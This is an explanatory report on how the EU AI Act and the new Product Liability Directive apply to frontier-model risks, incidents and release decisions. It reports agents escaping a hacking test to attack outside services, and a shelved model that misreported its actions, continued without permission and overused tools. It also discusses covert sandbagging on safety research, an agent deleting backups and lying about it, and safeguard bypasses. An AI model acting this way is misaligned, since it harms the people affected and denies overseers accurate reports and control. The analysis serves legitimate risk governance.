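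Anthropic needed to foresee a mistake in setting up a test. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing one. But a provider can check whether a supposedly sealed environment is connected to the internet without predicting the model's behaviour. The error was foreseeable because people often misconfigure computers, and its consequences were foreseeable because the model had been told to attack whatever it found.

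### Whether the Act applies to a model under test

It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers these harms than whether they are foreseeable, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model is placed on the market or put into service, but Article 55 covers risks from a model's development. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies and that the incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

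Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the main arguments from that report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

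The comparison makes good sense as policy, but it does not fit the wording of Article 2(8) very well. The exclusion depends on the stage a model has reached, and an escape that does damage in Europe does not mean anyone has placed the model on the market there.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that this includes what happened on Hugging Face's servers. But Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, which describes a planned trial rather than an accident. The Commission has a stronger argument in its view of when the duties begin. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that they apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the large pre-training run. A provider that has to assess a model from that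 point cannot leave out everything that happens before release.

The Commission's case is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) distinguished Sol from a "pre-release model", which implies that Sol was already on the market. If so, OpenAI was not testing Sol before placing it on the market. OpenAI might answer that the tested version, with fewer refusals, was not the one it sold. But under the Code, providers should test versions with few safeguards in order to assess the model they sell.

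That argument does not apply to the internal research model, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI never intended to sell. For that model, Scannell has the better case on the text alone. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the gap to the Act's tacit assumption that models can be meaningfully bounded at deployment, which works badly for agents that act on their own.

### Internal use

A company can also use a model internally for purposes other than testing. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it, and describes automated AI research as one of its most consequential uses. An unreleased model that writes a company's software every day is doing ordinary work, so the exclusion for testing does not clearly apply to it.

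In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out four ways to read the Act's rules on scope as covering internal deployment. He also examines objections, particularly one based on Article 2(6), which excludes models that a company develops and puts into service "solely" for scientific research and development. A company that uses a research model to improve a commercial chatbot may not meet this condition, because it may also have a commercial purpose.

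Recital 97 indicates that the obligations should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, so long as people's rights are not affected. This suggests that some internal use is covered, although the recital cannot create a duty by itself. A model that helps build ChatGPT could fall outside the exemption because the product depends on it, and so could a model that steals personal data, because the theft affects people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) advises companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

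The Code's glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. A signatory therefore has to consider what its own employees do with a model the Act covers, as well as what customers do. The definition cannot bring a model under the Act if the Act itself does not cover it.

### The Commission's information requests

The European Commission was already talking to both companies before its enforcement powers began, Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, from 26 August, places them in the same week.

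Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the developers. The Commission separately questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

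For several weeks, it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order and that the Commission could recall a model. Two days later, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had still not said whether the two companies were among the recipients.

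In October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews then named OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents the two companies supplied voluntarily insufficient. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or a later round.

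The Commission has most recently sent both companies further questions, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November, the Commission had not announced any finding that either company had infringed the Act.

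### Serious incidents and near misses

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. The deadline for an initial report depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
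| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so Anthropic had no deadline for its April events until it searched its records in July. Because a provider could otherwise avoid deadlines by not looking for incidents, the Code also requires methods for finding them, such as monitoring, checking media reports and research papers, and letting users report problems.

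The separate entry for cybersecurity breaches covers breaches that may fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition, in Article 3(49), was written for AI systems and depends on consequences such as death or serious damage to property. A break-in that copies some files may have none of those consequences. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

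OpenAI's conduct in September shows how unclear the threshold is. Cornelißen reports that the company filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no report about its agents' attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The attack took place in May, and outside researchers made it public on 11 September.

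Under Commitment 9, a signatory that reports a serious incident should include related patterns, such as data on near misses, but the Code does not require it to report a near miss alone. OpenAI's discovery in late May that an agent had reached the internet would probably not have required a report. This is unfortunate, because other providers can learn almost as much from a near miss as from a disaster. If OpenAI had shared that discovery in June, Anthropic might have checked its own test environments before some of its incidents happened.

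Once an incident is public, every provider of a similar model has to take it into account. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, no such provider could plausibly call an escape from a hacking test unforeseeable. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, partly by guessing credentials. If the test took place before 21 July, Google could dispute whether it should have expected this. Otherwise, it could only argue that its precautions were adequate.

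### Covert underperformance

A model can also depart from its instructions by secretly doing less than it was asked. Suppose a developer has a model write software for two equally difficult projects, and tells it that one is safety research and the other is meant to make models more capable. The model is covertly underperforming if, on the safety project, it drops approaches that work, makes up obstacles and does not disclose that it is holding back.

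This would be a failure of reliability, because the quality of the work would depend on what the model was told the work was for. But it would not be an ordinary error, since the model was able to do the work.

Such behaviour could be harder to detect than a break-in. In the Hugging Face case, many agents had written openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But an agent that gives up on purpose can look just like one that has failed at a hard task. The safety project's poor results might not raise suspicion on their own, so the developer would need to compare them with results on matched tasks.

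The consequences for risk assessment could be serious if a provider used such a model to build the tests and safeguards the assessment depends on. The Code's rule on deliberate underperformance, in Appendix 3.2, concerns models under evaluation. Here the model would be doing the research, so a provider would have to look for the problem under misalignment with human intent. An open refusal would do less damage, because the researchers would know that the work had not been done.

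## From a foreseen risk to a release decision

A provider that has foreseen a misuse or a failure still has to decide whether to release the model. Every capable model carries some risk, so the decision depends on how large the risk is, how far safeguards reduce it and how sure the provider can be of both estimates.

### The steps in the Code

Under Measure 3.3 in the European Commission's copy of the Code, a signatory models each systemic risk by working out how the events in its scenarios would lead from the AI model to the harm. Under Measure 3.4, the signatory estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of percentages and euros.

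Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to judge the result by criteria that it has described and justified in its safety framework. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For example, a model might reach one tier if it can help a novice make a known pathogen. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory also adds a safety margin.

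Under Measure 4.2, the signatory proceeds with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it withholds or restricts the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before its release. A provider acting in good faith may send an interim Model Report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late.

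### A worked example

This example is invented. Each year, 1,000 people attempt a harmful project that has five independent steps, all of them necessary. Without AI, each person has a 50% chance of completing each step, so the expected number of successes is

1,000 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 31

If everyone uses a model that raises the chance to 70% a step, the number becomes

1,000 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 168

A moderate improvement at each step therefore multiplies the number of successes by more than five. A less reliable model that raises the chance of success at each step to only 60% would lead to about 78 successes.

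Now suppose that safeguards stop 90% of these people from getting help from the 70% model, and that those people carry on unaided. The expected number of successes is

900 × 0.5⁵ + 100 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 28 + 17 = 45

The model adds about 14 of these, since 31 people would have succeeded without it. Under Measure 7.3, providers should compare the risk with safeguards in place (here 45) to the risk from the fully elicited model (here 168).

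The provider also needs an estimate of severity. If the average success causes €10 million of damage, the model adds about €137 million of damage a year. But the average is also €10 million if 99 successes cost €1 million each and one costs €901 million. A provider that looked only at the average would overlook the €901 million success, which is the one most likely to matter for systemic risk.

### Which assumption matters most

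The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Total successes | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original example with safeguards | 45 | 14 |
| Success with the model is 80% a step | 61 | 30 |
| Safeguards stop 80% of people | 59 | 27 |
| Unaided success is 60% a step | 87 | 9 |
| Another 1,000 people try because the model exists | 90 | 59 |
| Safeguards fail completely | 168 | 137 |

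A change of ten percentage points in the success rate with the model affects the added harm more than the same change in any other figure, because that rate applies to all five steps. The safeguards' block rate has almost as large an effect, and it can change much more suddenly. If someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, a block rate of 90% may fall to almost nothing in a day. The safeguards probably matter most when each figure is varied over its plausible range.

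If people succeed more often without the model, total harm is higher but the model adds less to it. A provider that overestimates what people can do alone will therefore underestimate the harm its model adds.

The assumption that the steps are independent is easy to overlook. Suppose half of the 1,000 people are skilled and have a 70% chance of success at each step without AI, while the other half have a 30% chance. The average is still 50%, but about 85 people succeed, nearly all of them skilled, rather than the 31 found by multiplying the average success rates.

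### What the safety margin has to cover

Under Measure 4.1, the margin must allow for changes in the sources of risk, errors in the assessment and failures of the safeguards. In the example, new tools released after the model might raise success with it to 80% per step. Poor elicitation might have led testers to measure 60% when real misusers can reach 70%. The safeguards might stop only half of the people who seek help.

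Such errors multiply. If people using the model have an 80% chance of success at each step and the safeguards stop half of the people, the model adds 148 successes, about 11 times the original estimate.

They also tend to occur together, because a provider that underestimates a model is likely to give it weaker safeguards. Constantin (2026) gives an example in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computation.

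Suppose the provider in the example will accept at most 20 added successes a year. The original estimate of 14 is within the limit, but the model would exceed it if success rose to 80% a step. The provider should therefore improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. If the new safeguards stop 97% of people, the model adds about four successes. Even if success rose to 80% a step and twice as many people as expected got past the safeguards, it would add about 18, which is still within the limit.

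No realistic margin covers a complete failure of the safeguards. The provider therefore needs a way to notice such a failure quickly and suspend access, but it cannot suspend access to a model that people have already downloaded.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. It does mention the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which suggests a practical starting point. If a provider's past risk estimates were often too low by a factor of three, it should aim to keep its estimated risk at or below a third of its limit.

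### When the justification no longer holds

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report describes how the provider reached its decision and lists the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the example, at a 70% success rate per step, the model adds more than 20 successes if the safeguards stop fewer than about 85% of people. At 80%, the safeguards have to stop about 93% of people to keep the model from exceeding that limit. The provider could promise to reopen its assessment if the measured block rate falls below 93%. A condition such as "if the risks change significantly" would be much less useful, because people could argue indefinitely about whether it had been met.

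Measure 7.6 requires an update when one of the stated conditions occurs. Other grounds include a material change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and new evidence that the original tests were misleading. The provider has a reasonable time to respond to such discoveries. If the provider plans a change to the model that requires an update, such as giving it a new tool, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

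### Published models of cyber misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), from SaferAI and other organisations, tried to make similar calculations for real attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state institutions. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage from a successful attack.

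They first estimated these figures without AI, using threat intelligence and past cases. They then estimated how the figures would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. Finally, they drew many random combinations from the ranges to see how uncertain the total was.

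The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. These decreases may therefore reflect the method more than the attackers. The risk rose further when the researchers assumed a model that could solve every benchmark task they used, which is probably closer to the situation at the end of 2026.

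The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Once these estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked the figure without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

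Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar formula to convert companies' cyber thresholds into expected damage. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then adjust for how a company releases its model. A public online service has a factor of 1, restricted access has a lower one, and a downloadable model may have a higher one. These factors are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a figure.

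Another approach is to ask experts about the final outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 types of risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts still put five types above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

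If the 24 risks were independent, those last figures would imply a more than 70% chance of at least one catastrophe. The risks clearly overlap, but the calculation shows how hard it is to interpret people's answers about many rare events. The survey can help a provider choose what to study, but it cannot settle whether to release a particular model, because the experts were not asked about any specific model.

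### Whether such numbers are falsely precise

A sceptic could say that these figures are mostly guesses presented as measurements. If the 70% success rate in the worked example is uncertain by ten percentage points either way, the 168 successes without safeguards could be anything from 78 to 328. People in a meeting may still give a precise figure more weight than an admission of ignorance. A company that is keen to release its model can also adjust the assumptions until the result falls below the limit. For harms to fundamental rights, Gasiola and colleagues also note the objection that putting a number on the value of a right may be inherently contradictory.

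Murray and colleagues reply that detailed numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree and correct one another. When two people call a risk "moderate", one may be thinking of ten successes and the other of 1,000. The label depends on guesses similar to those behind the numbers, but readers can't see them. Murray and colleagues also argue that a company that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, and point out that the nuclear industry moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment over time.

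The comparison with nuclear power has limits. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The reply is a convincing reason to do the calculation and publish it, but a less convincing reason to treat the result as a pass mark. Much of the benefit is also lost if the provider keeps its figures confidential, because only the AI Office can then challenge them.

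How much the imprecision matters depends on the limit. If the provider in the example would accept 500 added successes, the model would be acceptable even with an 80% success rate per step and no safeguards, because it would add only 296. If the limit were five, the original version would fail without any margin. Between these extremes, the decision may depend on figures that nobody knows well. The provider should then report a range and base its decision on the less favourable end.

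### How three companies set their thresholds

Companies' own frameworks rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues compare the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic:

| Company and version | Threshold for cyber misuse | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Two levels, High and Critical | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One level | Whether its help with attacks adds severe expected harm |
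| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | Anthropic tests cyber abilities, but no result commits it to particular safeguards |

The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if it can automate attacks but few people would use it for them. Anthropic's previous policy described the danger but postponed setting a threshold. The February version dropped the category. A signatory of the Code needs measurable tiers for cyber offence, though it could set them in a separate document.

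OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian requirements. The framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

In the second weapons tier, a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the baseline at 2021 is useful because the added risk then does not appear to shrink as widely available models improve. In the worked example, the unsafeguarded model adds 137 successes if unaided people have a 50% chance of succeeding at each step, but only 90 if widely available models have already raised that chance to 60%.

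The framework describes harmful manipulation without setting tiers for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. The influence campaigns of October 2026 give this some support, because tests of persuasion would largely have missed them. But monitoring after release cannot inform the decision to release. Measure 4.1 also lets signatories omit tiers only for risks outside the four specified ones, and harmful manipulation is one of the four. The public framework is a summary, so the AI Office may have received more detail.

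OpenAI's framework has no tiers for reliability itself, and where reliability does appear, the framework treats it as making a model more dangerous. A model that reliably completes complex software projects is in a higher loss-of-control tier than one that manages only well-defined coding tasks. This makes sense for misuse but does little to address accidents, because a model that often gave hospitals wrong doses would not move up a tier. Anterola and colleagues also leave out reliability when they compare the three companies, covering only cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research.

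Reaching the highest threshold does not necessarily prevent a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. The model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

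The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework has the same wording as the Critical level, so GPT-6 Astra has presumably reached it. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the successor had been due in October.

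OpenAI's new model was better at completing difficult tasks without human help, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had regressed in two areas and was not reliable enough to release safely. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

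These faults make each other worse. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes the backups without asking. If it reports the deletion, the user may still be able to recover the backups. If it instead reports that it removed only temporary files, the user may not discover the loss until months later, when the backups are needed.

Both faults are propensities, which the Code's tiers need not include. A provider that looked only at capability tiers might have released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same protections as its predecessor. OpenAI instead stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, although it had released the predecessor with a Critical cyber capability.

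The decision is good evidence that behavioural tests can lead a company to stop a release even when it has commercial reasons to go ahead. Still, OpenAI already had a new and very capable model on the market, so it gave up less by stopping. Comparing a model with its predecessor can also show only whether it has become more deceptive, and a model that is no worse than its predecessor may still be too deceptive to release.

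If OpenAI cancels the release, it must still decide whether its own staff may use the model, because Measure 4.2 also applies to internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment.

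## Foreseeable use and defect in European product liability

A provider that breaches Article 55 may be fined, but the fine does not compensate people its model has injured, who have to sue for compensation. In Europe they can often rely on product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, sets new rules and replaces a directive from 1985. Foreseeability matters here mainly because it helps determine the uses for which a product has to be safe.

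### When the new rules apply

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. A model released on 1 December stays under the old rules. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software at all. A later update may bring such a model under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. For example, an update might turn a chatbot that only answers questions into an agent that controls household appliances.

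The member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), of the law firm Reed Smith, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, while Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

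If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a claimant there cannot normally rely on it directly against a private company, because directives bind governments. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to read a new right to evidence into an old statute.

### Whether a model is a product

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. Recital 13 of the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. It does not mention AI models, but a model is very likely covered as software or as a component, which can be any intangible item that a manufacturer builds into a product.

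Suppose a software firm builds a medical-records assistant on another company's model, and an error in the model leads to a patient's injury. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, the patient can sue both companies. The model's provider has a defence if the defect came from the assistant's design or the firm's instructions.

Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. A provider could argue that a chatbot's answer is information. The better view is that the claim concerns the software that produced the answer, because a chatbot, unlike an e-book, writes something new for each user. But a court might disagree if the only harm came from someone reading the answer and believing it. The provider's argument is much weaker for agents, which can delete files or unlock doors without anyone reading anything.

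The exemption for free and open-source software covers only software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services would struggle to qualify.

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of private data. They cannot claim for financial loss alone, invasion of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about an AI agent from JPMorgan, which makes the customer bear any losses the agent causes. The directive would not help a customer whose agent made a bad trade.

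### What makes a product defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large. An injured programmer's knowledge that language models make mistakes therefore does not make a chatbot any less defective.

An error does not always make a product defective. Few people would think they are entitled to a chatbot that never gets a date wrong, and a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. People may expect more safety from products whose failure is more dangerous, and recital 30 gives life-sustaining medical devices as an example where expectations are especially high. One dangerous answer in 10,000 might be tolerable in a general assistant that refers people to a doctor, but not in an app that calculates insulin doses. The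 directive sets no acceptable error rate, so courts will have to work one out case by case or judge particular failures instead.

Article 7(2) requires courts to consider all the circumstances, and several of those it lists are especially relevant to AI, including the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs to free disk space, the provider cannot escape liability simply by showing that nobody predicted the deletion. However, there may be no loss to compensate if the owner has a free backup.

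Courts also consider the reasonably foreseeable effects on a product of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A provider that lets its assistant control smart-home devices should expect some devices to send faulty readings. If a broken thermometer reports 5°C in a hot nursery and the assistant turns the heating to maximum, the assistant may be defective as well as the thermometer.

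The date a court uses to judge a product depends on who controls the product. For an ordinary ladder, it is the date of sale. For software that the manufacturer can still update, it is the date the software leaves the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer still has control when the damage occurs, the date of the damage counts, according to the German government's explanatory notes to its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill behind Germany's new law.

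This affects the earlier example of a provider that releases a model in March, three months before researchers publish a new way to misuse it. If the provider runs the model as an online service and someone is injured in September, the court applies the safety expectations of September. It is less clear what happens if people have downloaded the model. The provider can publish a safer version, which may count as being able to supply updates, but it cannot make anyone install that version.

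### Which kinds of misuse count

Article 7 mentions only "reasonably foreseeable use". Under recital 31, this includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Some foreseeable misuse therefore falls outside the term because it is unreasonable.

Trusting a wrong medical answer will usually count as reasonably foreseeable. Millions of people ask chatbots about their health, the products are designed to answer fluently, and a frightened parent may not look for a second opinion. Such trust is often ordinary use rather than misuse. Under recital 31, a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, though it may influence what the public expects. A user has a weaker case if they ignore the chatbot's instruction to call an ambulance and instead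 follow something it said earlier in the conversation.

Defeating a safeguard is harder to classify, because much depends on who does it and how. A 14-year-old who gets dangerous dieting advice by saying it is for a story has behaved much as children do, and the provider should have expected it. An adult who spends a week adapting published attack code to make a model explain how to mix toxic gases, and is then injured by the gas, has probably acted unreasonably. How easily users can get round a safeguard is a good guide. If an ordinary user can do it by accident, for instance because refusals weaken in long conversations, it makes little sense to call the user unreasonable.

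Using a product to commit a crime generally falls outside foreseeable use. Recital 46 describes foreseeable use as including use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Because that description explains one rule of evidence, a claimant could argue that it does not limit Article 7. But it would be odd for "foreseeable use" to have a wider meaning in Article 7 than in the evidence rule a few articles later, and the word "unreasonable" in recital 31 also supports the narrower reading.

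The AI Act differs from product liability law in that the misuse a provider must anticipate can include crime, as the 2026 ban on systems that generate sexual abuse material shows. The difference makes sense, because making a manufacturer pay for a criminal's actions goes further than making it assess the risk of them.

Victims of crime sometimes do have a claim, however. A product can be defective because it is too easy to attack, and the directive expressly includes cybersecurity among the relevant requirements. If a burglar tells a home assistant through an open window to unlock the front door, and it does, the householder, who was using it normally, can complain that it should have rejected the command. It is much less certain that a model is defective towards a stranger whom a criminal uses it to plan to attack.

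### Proving a defect

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This could be nearly impossible in AI cases, because the claimant may know only what appeared on the screen, while the provider has the test results and usage records. Articles 9 and 10 make proof easier.

Suppose a woman follows a chatbot's advice about a medicine and ends up in hospital. Once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the saved conversation and her medical records, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. This can include new documents the provider must compile from information it already has, and the court can require them to be understandable. Disclosure has to be necessary and proportionate, so she cannot demand every email about the model.

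The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The provider fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

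The recitals of the EU's Product Liability Directive give an exploding glass bottle as their example of an obvious malfunction. A chatbot that recommends 100 times the safe dose of a medicine might also qualify, but one that overlooks a rare interaction between two medicines probably would not.

A further presumption applies if the case is so complex that the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure. She then has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability. If the evidence suggests a 70% chance that the chatbot was defective, she might lose under the usual standard but win with this presumption. Under recital 48, she does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that her difficulties are excessive.

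The provider can rebut all these presumptions. In the medicine case, it might show from its records that the chatbot gave the right dose and that the woman misread it.

The rules will differ slightly between countries. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden left the word "excessive" out of their proposals, which could make the last presumption easier to use. The directive does not expressly permit this omission. The lawyers expect claimants to look for the most favourable country in which to sue.

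### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence makes foresight relevant in a system where liability otherwise does not depend on fault.

The European Court of Justice interpreted the 1985 directive's equivalent defence in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95. The British statute protected a producer if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission objected that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a company could avoid liability by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

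The Court dismissed the case, mainly because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the statute in that way. But it interpreted the defence strictly. The standard is the most advanced knowledge in any field, regardless of the industry's usual practice, and the producer is presumed to have had that knowledge. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The Court left national courts to decide what "accessible" means.

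This standard is more demanding than reasonable foreseeability. A careful provider might reasonably miss a paper published two days before its model's release, but under the Court's test the paper was probably accessible, so the defence fails. A competitor's unpublished test results were probably not accessible. If the provider's own tests revealed the defect, the defect was discoverable, even if nobody else knew about it.

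The cost of testing may also matter less in product liability than in regulation. A regulator might accept that a provider could not test hundreds of thousands of answers for every rare error, but a court could still find that the defect was discoverable because the methods for such a test exist.

As with foreseeability, the result depends on how one describes the defect. The directive refers to whether "the defectiveness could be discovered", which suggests that the defect is a general weakness, such as the tendency to invent facts, rather than a single wrong answer. On that reading, the defence will rarely succeed for hallucination. It is more likely to succeed for a new kind of behaviour, such as agents adopting one another's goals, if no one had observed it before.

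The defence is even weaker if the provider keeps control of the model after release. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of release or while the manufacturer controls the product. If a provider releases a model in March, a defect becomes discoverable in June, and the provider still runs the model in September, it will struggle to rely on the state of knowledge in March.

Countries may also restrict the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Lanphear and colleagues, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

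### When someone else contributes to the damage

Under Article 13(1), a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. For example, an intruder might exploit a weakness in an AI assistant to turn off the heating in an empty house, causing the pipes to freeze and burst and doing €20,000 of damage. If the weakness made the assistant defective, the owner can recover the full €20,000 from the manufacturer, even though the intruder was more to blame. The manufacturer may then try to recover some of it from the intruder, if the intruder can be found.

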